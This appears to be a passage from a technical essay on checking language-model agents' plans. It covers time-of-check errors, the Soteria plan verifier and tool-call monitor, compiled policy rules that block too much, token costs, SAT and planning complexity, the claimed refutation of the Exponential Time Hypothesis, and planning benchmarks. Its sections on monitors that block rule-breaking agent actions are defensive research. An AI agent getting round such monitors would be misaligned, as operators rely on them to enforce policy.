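A plan can also fail because the world changes between the check and the action. Suppose an airline's agent confirms that a customer hasn't flown, but the flight departs with the customer on board before the agent cancels the reservation. The cancellation still satisfies the formal rule that He and colleagues use in Soteria, because the log contains the required check.

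Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to study it in language-model agents. They rewrote prompts, monitored whether the relevant state had changed, and fused the check and the action into one tool. Together these measures reduced the share of executed runs with the vulnerability only from 12% to 8%. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that use web browsers, where a page can change between the agent's choice of what to click and the click taking effect, so the click may do something else.

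Testing each action's preconditions again just before it runs leaves less time for the state to change, but doesn't eliminate that time. For an irreversible action, it is safest for the tool itself to do the test as part of the same operation that performs the action. For example, an airline's booking system could check whether the customer has flown as part of the cancellation operation, and refuse to cancel the reservation if so. For reversible actions, it may be enough to stop if the test fails and plan again from the new state.

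### Checking an agent's actions before they run

He and colleagues tested Soteria, using both its plan verifier and its tool-call monitor, on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work such as editing files. Each benchmark needed 24 to 41 formulas, and each set took a few hours to write and check with a language model's help.

Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, but the share of tasks completed ranged from 9.3% to 90.4%, so a system can meet the guarantee and still complete few tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of the airline tasks, while the best of four alternatives completed 56.0% without a violation.

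The researchers also tested Soteria on the 50 airline tasks, adding its components one at a time. Success in the table means completing the task without breaking a rule.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With plan verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
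| With ready-made sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan prevented few violations by itself, because some plans weren't fully verified and the executor, which is one of the trusted parts, could depart from the plan. A monitor that checks only the next call can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent do something later, such as read a file back after writing it. Soteria's plan verification checks that every route to completion includes any required later step.

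There were zero violations partly because the monitor blocks calls with the same formulas that define a violation. He et al. also corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new ones. The monitor also checks what each tool returns, and the system stops the run if a result breaks the tool's contract.

Yu and colleagues measured violations with reference rules that were separate from the compiled ones. In airline service, the share of state-changing calls that broke a reference rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and in retail from 30.8% to 6.9%. The remaining violations give some idea of what a compiled policy misses. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353.

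Compiled rules can also block too much. Of the 79 candidate rules that a language model extracted from the airline policy, 29 had structural defects. One rule from the retail policy required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that identify customers. The system would never have broken a rule, but no conversation could have got past identifying the customer.

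A robot's starting state is estimated from sensor data, so even the first assumption of the proof is an estimate. Rules written by language models have also been incomplete in this setting. Yu and colleagues cite results for AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules while an agent runs. Its model-written rules for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings had a precision of 96% but a recall of 71%, so the cases they flagged were usually correct, but they missed 29% of the cases they should have caught.

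## What the loop costs and when it is worth using

To set up a system that checks plans, people write and test the specification, mostly once per domain. In every round, the model reads a prompt and writes an answer, and its provider charges by the token, which is a word or part of one. The solver or validator uses computing time on every check.

With few requests, the specification is usually the largest cost. Suppose an expert takes eight hours to write it, roughly in line with the few hours that each of Soteria's rule sets took, and charges $100 an hour. The $800 total comes to $80 per request over ten requests and 8 cents per request over 10,000. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system in which GPT-5-mini chooses the next repair after each failure. The paper puts the cost of those choices at about 18 cents per task, which would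 reach $800 after about 4,400 tasks.

People's time can also cost more than the model. At $30 an hour, a user who spends one minute confirming the goal adds 50 cents to each request.

### How the token bill grows with the rounds

As noted earlier, keeping the whole history makes the prompt longer in every round. If the base prompt has P tokens and each failed plan with its feedback adds F, the number of tokens the model reads over n rounds is

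nP + F · n(n − 1)/2

With P = 2,000, F = 500 and 15 rounds, the model reads 30,000 + 52,500 = 82,500 tokens, while resampling 15 times takes only the 30,000. Stechly and colleagues describe the token use of resampling as "quadratically lower", and the history term, which is the difference between the two totals, grows with the square of n. The ratio between the totals is 1 + F(n − 1)/(2P), which grows linearly, from 1.25 after three rounds to 2.75 after 15.

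Prompt caching changes these figures because many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. The next table uses an assumed price of a tenth of the normal rate for that part, though real discounts and conditions vary.

| What the prompt keeps over 15 rounds | Tokens read | Newly processed | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history (resampling) | 30,000 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
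| The last three attempts | 49,500 | 20,000 | 22,950 |
| All attempts | 82,500 | 9,000 | 16,350 |

Caching makes both methods much cheaper, but it saves more on resampling because the prompt never changes. With caching, sending the full history also costs less than sending a shortened one, because dropping the oldest attempt shifts everything after the base prompt and the provider has to process that text again. A builder who shortens the history to save money should check how the provider charges for cached text.

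These totals leave out the model's answers, which often cost more than the prompts. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single problem. One such answer is nearly as long as all the prompts in the 15-round loop combined.

We can use the same numbers to work out how much the feedback has to raise the chance of success. Without caching, the model processes a 9,000-token prompt in round 15, compared with 2,000 tokens for a fresh attempt. If we count only prompt tokens, round 15 has to be 4.5 times as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt to be worth running instead. If each answer adds another 20,000 tokens, the totals are 29,000 and 22,000, and round 15 only has to be about 1.3 times as likely to succeed.

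### Why checking a plan is easier than finding one

The corrected twelve-step plan for the six blocks has 27 preconditions and three goals, so a validator needs 30 look-ups in total, plus a few updates after each action. The work of checking grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

Finding a plan can be far harder. Deciding whether a planning problem with true/false facts has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the program runs. "Complete" means that planning is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, including SAT.

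Even the shortest plan may be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest plan for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. A validator can check each move quickly, but it has to check them all.

The number of possible states can also grow very fast. Six blocks and one hand allow 7,057 states, which a conventional planner can list almost instantly, but twenty blocks allow about 6 × 10²⁰. PSPACE-completeness describes the worst cases, though, and the blocks domain isn't one of them. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this strategy.

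Checking also becomes harder when parts of the starting state are unknown. Thirty independent true-or-false unknowns give about a billion possible starting states, and a validator would have to run the plan from each one. A SAT solver can often rule out large groups of states at once, but determining whether any starting state makes the plan fail is itself a SAT problem and can be very slow in the worst case.

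### Where SMT checks slow down

Statements about all integers, like those in the printed Z3 code for the blocks, slow a solver down because it has to choose which integers to substitute and may keep trying new ones until it runs out of time. Writing out the rule for each combination of blocks avoids this, but the formulas become very large as the number of blocks grows. A rule about pairs of blocks has 36 cases for six blocks and 10,000 for a hundred.

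Multiplying two unknown numbers can also make a constraint hard to solve. Suppose the distance of a delivery leg must equal speed times driving time. If speed and time are both unknown, this constraint is nonlinear. No program can decide every formula of this kind over the integers, and the known methods for real numbers can take extremely long. A plan often fixes one of the factors. At a planned speed of 60 km/h, the constraint becomes distance = 60 × time, which is linear and much easier to solve, so it helps to substitute the plan's values before calling the solver.

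Longer plans also make the formula longer. The formula for a 1,000-step plan with six blocks has 49,049 fact variables and 72,000 action variables. When the plan is fixed, unit propagation assigns their values one after another, and the running time grows roughly with the plan's length. If the solver also has to choose the actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 72.

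### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about the worst cases of SAT. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it in 1999. It held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, where each clause lists at most three alternatives, needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes ETH, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both results have proofs in Lean.

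OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions, and for a formula with n variables and m clauses it takes time

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The O in the exponent hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. It is still about one third at n = 10¹²⁶, which far exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If the hidden constant were 3, the algorithm would be no faster than trying every assignment until n exceeded 10¹²⁶.

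The actual constants are much worse. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced them through the proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, they found that the proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment unless the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the version of the algorithm that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory.

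Anthropic's algorithm is just as far from practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated the problem size at which it would overtake the best earlier methods. For counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the analysis and the algorithm lowered that point from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm of the same general design can improve on earlier methods for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, counting only the main term of the running time. According to Majdoddin, both refutation papers say plainly that their algorithms are not meant to be run.

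The formula for the twelve-step blocks plan has 1,501 variables. Practical solvers handle such formulas with conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a variable's value and propagates the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

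Worst-case bounds were already a poor guide to practical speed. In the worst case, the best earlier methods for 3-SAT take about 1.307ⁿ steps, or more than 10¹⁷⁴ for 1,501 variables. Yet unit propagation refutes the flawed blocks plan without guessing the value of any variable.

The refutation matters more for theory. Researchers had used ETH, and a stronger version refuted with it, to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithms. Those arguments no longer work, but their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes an older, weaker assumption as a replacement. It rules out algorithms that take time 2 to the power n¹⁻ᵉ for any constant e > 0. Neither refutation gives an algorithm that fast, and the usual way of deriving hardness results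 still works with the weaker assumption. The proof that planning is PSPACE-complete does not depend on ETH.

Fortnow also explains that the new algorithm doesn't help with many other hard problems because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In planning, for example, an encoding of twenty blocks over 80 steps has 99,721 variables, although the blocks have only about 2⁶⁹ arrangements. The algorithm would have to cut the exponent by a factor of more than 1,400 just to match a program that lists every arrangement.

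### How well current models plan unaided

The strongest reason to reconsider the loop is that models now often produce a valid plan on the first attempt. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

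Every problem also had a disguised version, in which random strings replaced all the names.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (older conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
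| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the disguised domains, including Sokoban, from their structure. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, so familiarity can't explain most of its success. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

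Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu are good at different problems. Gemini solved 44 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with 23 for the planner, and all 45 Spanner problems, compared with 30. The planner solved 31 Rovers problems to Gemini's 16, and all 45 problems with lifts to Gemini's 36. Taking the better of the two in each domain gives a total of 279 out of 360, and a system that ran both would solve at least that many.

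Corrêa and colleagues report that conventional planners typically solve a problem within seconds on one processor core, while language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. The comparison also accepts any valid plan, and conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when users need the shortest one.

A language model's claim that a goal is out of reach needs particular caution. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open-weight models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger size and longer reasoning helped the models judge whether an action is possible and what it changes, but barely helped them judge which actions and facts can ever become possible from a given state. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the strongest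 models, but it supports leaving proofs of impossibility to a solver.

### Agents that write and repair the planning files

Corrêa and colleagues' models started from finished PDDL, which most users don't have. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, start from ordinary language. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into a structured list of objects, goals and constraints, and then into a PDDL domain and problem.
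2. A conventional planner searches for a plan.
3. A coordinating model reads the logs and chooses a repair agent, which is a prompt for a particular job such as correcting syntax or restoring a missing constraint. It can also write a new prompt for the case at hand.
4. The planner tries again, within a budget of four steps for generating and refining the files.
5. The model translates the final plan back into ordinary language.

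The loop therefore corrects the planning files, and the planner finds the actions. La Malfa and colleagues compared the loop with the same models planning directly, on four PlanBench tasks and the calendar, meeting and trip tasks from Google's Natural Plan. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | PlanBench, direct | PlanBench, with agents | Natural Plan, direct | Natural Plan, with agents |
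|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 91.6% | 38.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% | 57.8% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

The agents helped GPT-5-mini on both benchmarks and made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which had little left to gain. On long Sokoban problems, they raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13% to 34% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A model that can already solve a problem may fail if it mistranslates it.

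GPT-5.4 gained the most on PlanBench, but its direct score is hard to believe because it would make GPT-5.4 a much worse planner than the smaller GPT-5-mini. The grading may partly explain the low score. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference answer, so a valid plan that differed from the reference could be marked wrong. When it judged the same results three times, the success rates varied by up to 12 percentage points. The reference answers also have faults. Those for trips count a travel day towards both cities, and GPT-5-mini lost marks when its own plans counted the day only towards the city of departure.

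The agents in the comparison also had several steps, while the direct planner had only one answer. There was no resampling baseline, so some of GPT-5-mini's gain may come from the extra attempts.

Mangannavar and colleagues found that with GPT-5-mini coordinating the loop, a PlanBench task took an average of 2.8 repair steps and 4.8 model calls. The success rates they list for this baseline are the same as La Malfa and colleagues', so they aren't independent confirmation of those results. Mangannavar and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to choose the repairs, using only runs that had ended in a valid plan. This reduced the number of calls to 2.2 and the cost of choosing repairs from 18 cents to 0.4 cents per task, not counting the repairs themselves. The success rate was 94.9%.

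Part of the saving came from fixed rules, which need no trained model. They start over if the domain is empty, correct any syntax error, and stop if the plan is valid. These rules covered about a third of all decisions. But no choice of repair helps when the files are correct and the planner runs out of time.

### Choosing a method

The sensible order that uses the fewest resources is to start with the methods that need the least from a language model and try others only when those fail.

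1. **Decide whether a formal specification is worth writing.** For a handful of requests it may not be. GPT-5 judged PlanBench plans more accurately on its own than through a formal model that it wrote afresh for each plan, as Ramani and colleagues found. A strong model and a careful reader may then be enough, without any guarantee. The case for a specification improves when many requests share one domain or a bad plan could do serious damage.

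2. **If the whole problem is in PDDL, run a conventional planner.** It often needs only seconds, and it is the right tool when the user wants the shortest plan or a proof that none exists. A time limit keeps the cost down. If the request is in ordinary words but the rules are complete, a model can translate it for the planner or solver, as in the itinerary systems. La Malfa and colleagues' results suggest that this helps weaker models most.

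3. **If the planner times out, or some rules exist only as separate checks, ask a strong model once and check the answer.** Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of Corrêa and colleagues' problems this way, including many that the best planner missed. The check costs almost nothing compared with the answer. On problems as easy as PlanBench's, Gemini 3 Flash succeeds about 97% of the time, so a retry would rarely be needed.

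4. **After a rejection, resample if the model's answers vary and some of them are valid on similar problems.** With GPT-4, 25 fresh attempts beat every kind of feedback in three of four domains. Resampling also keeps the prompt short and easy to cache, and the attempts can run at the same time, which matters if a user is waiting. It is a poor choice when the answers keep failing in the same way.

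5. **Use the full loop when failures repeat and the checker can point to a fault that the model can fix.** For plans, the best-supported message is the first failing step with its unmet precondition, which beat resampling in Blocksworld with GPT-4. Since current models usually need few rounds, a limit of three or four keeps the cost of the history small.

6. **If thousands of problems come from one domain, have the model write a program for the domain.** New problems then need no model calls.

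The choice between resampling and feedback is the least certain of these, because the evidence on plans comes from GPT-4. A builder can settle it for a particular model by trying both on the same rejected plans and comparing how many valid plans each produces per dollar.
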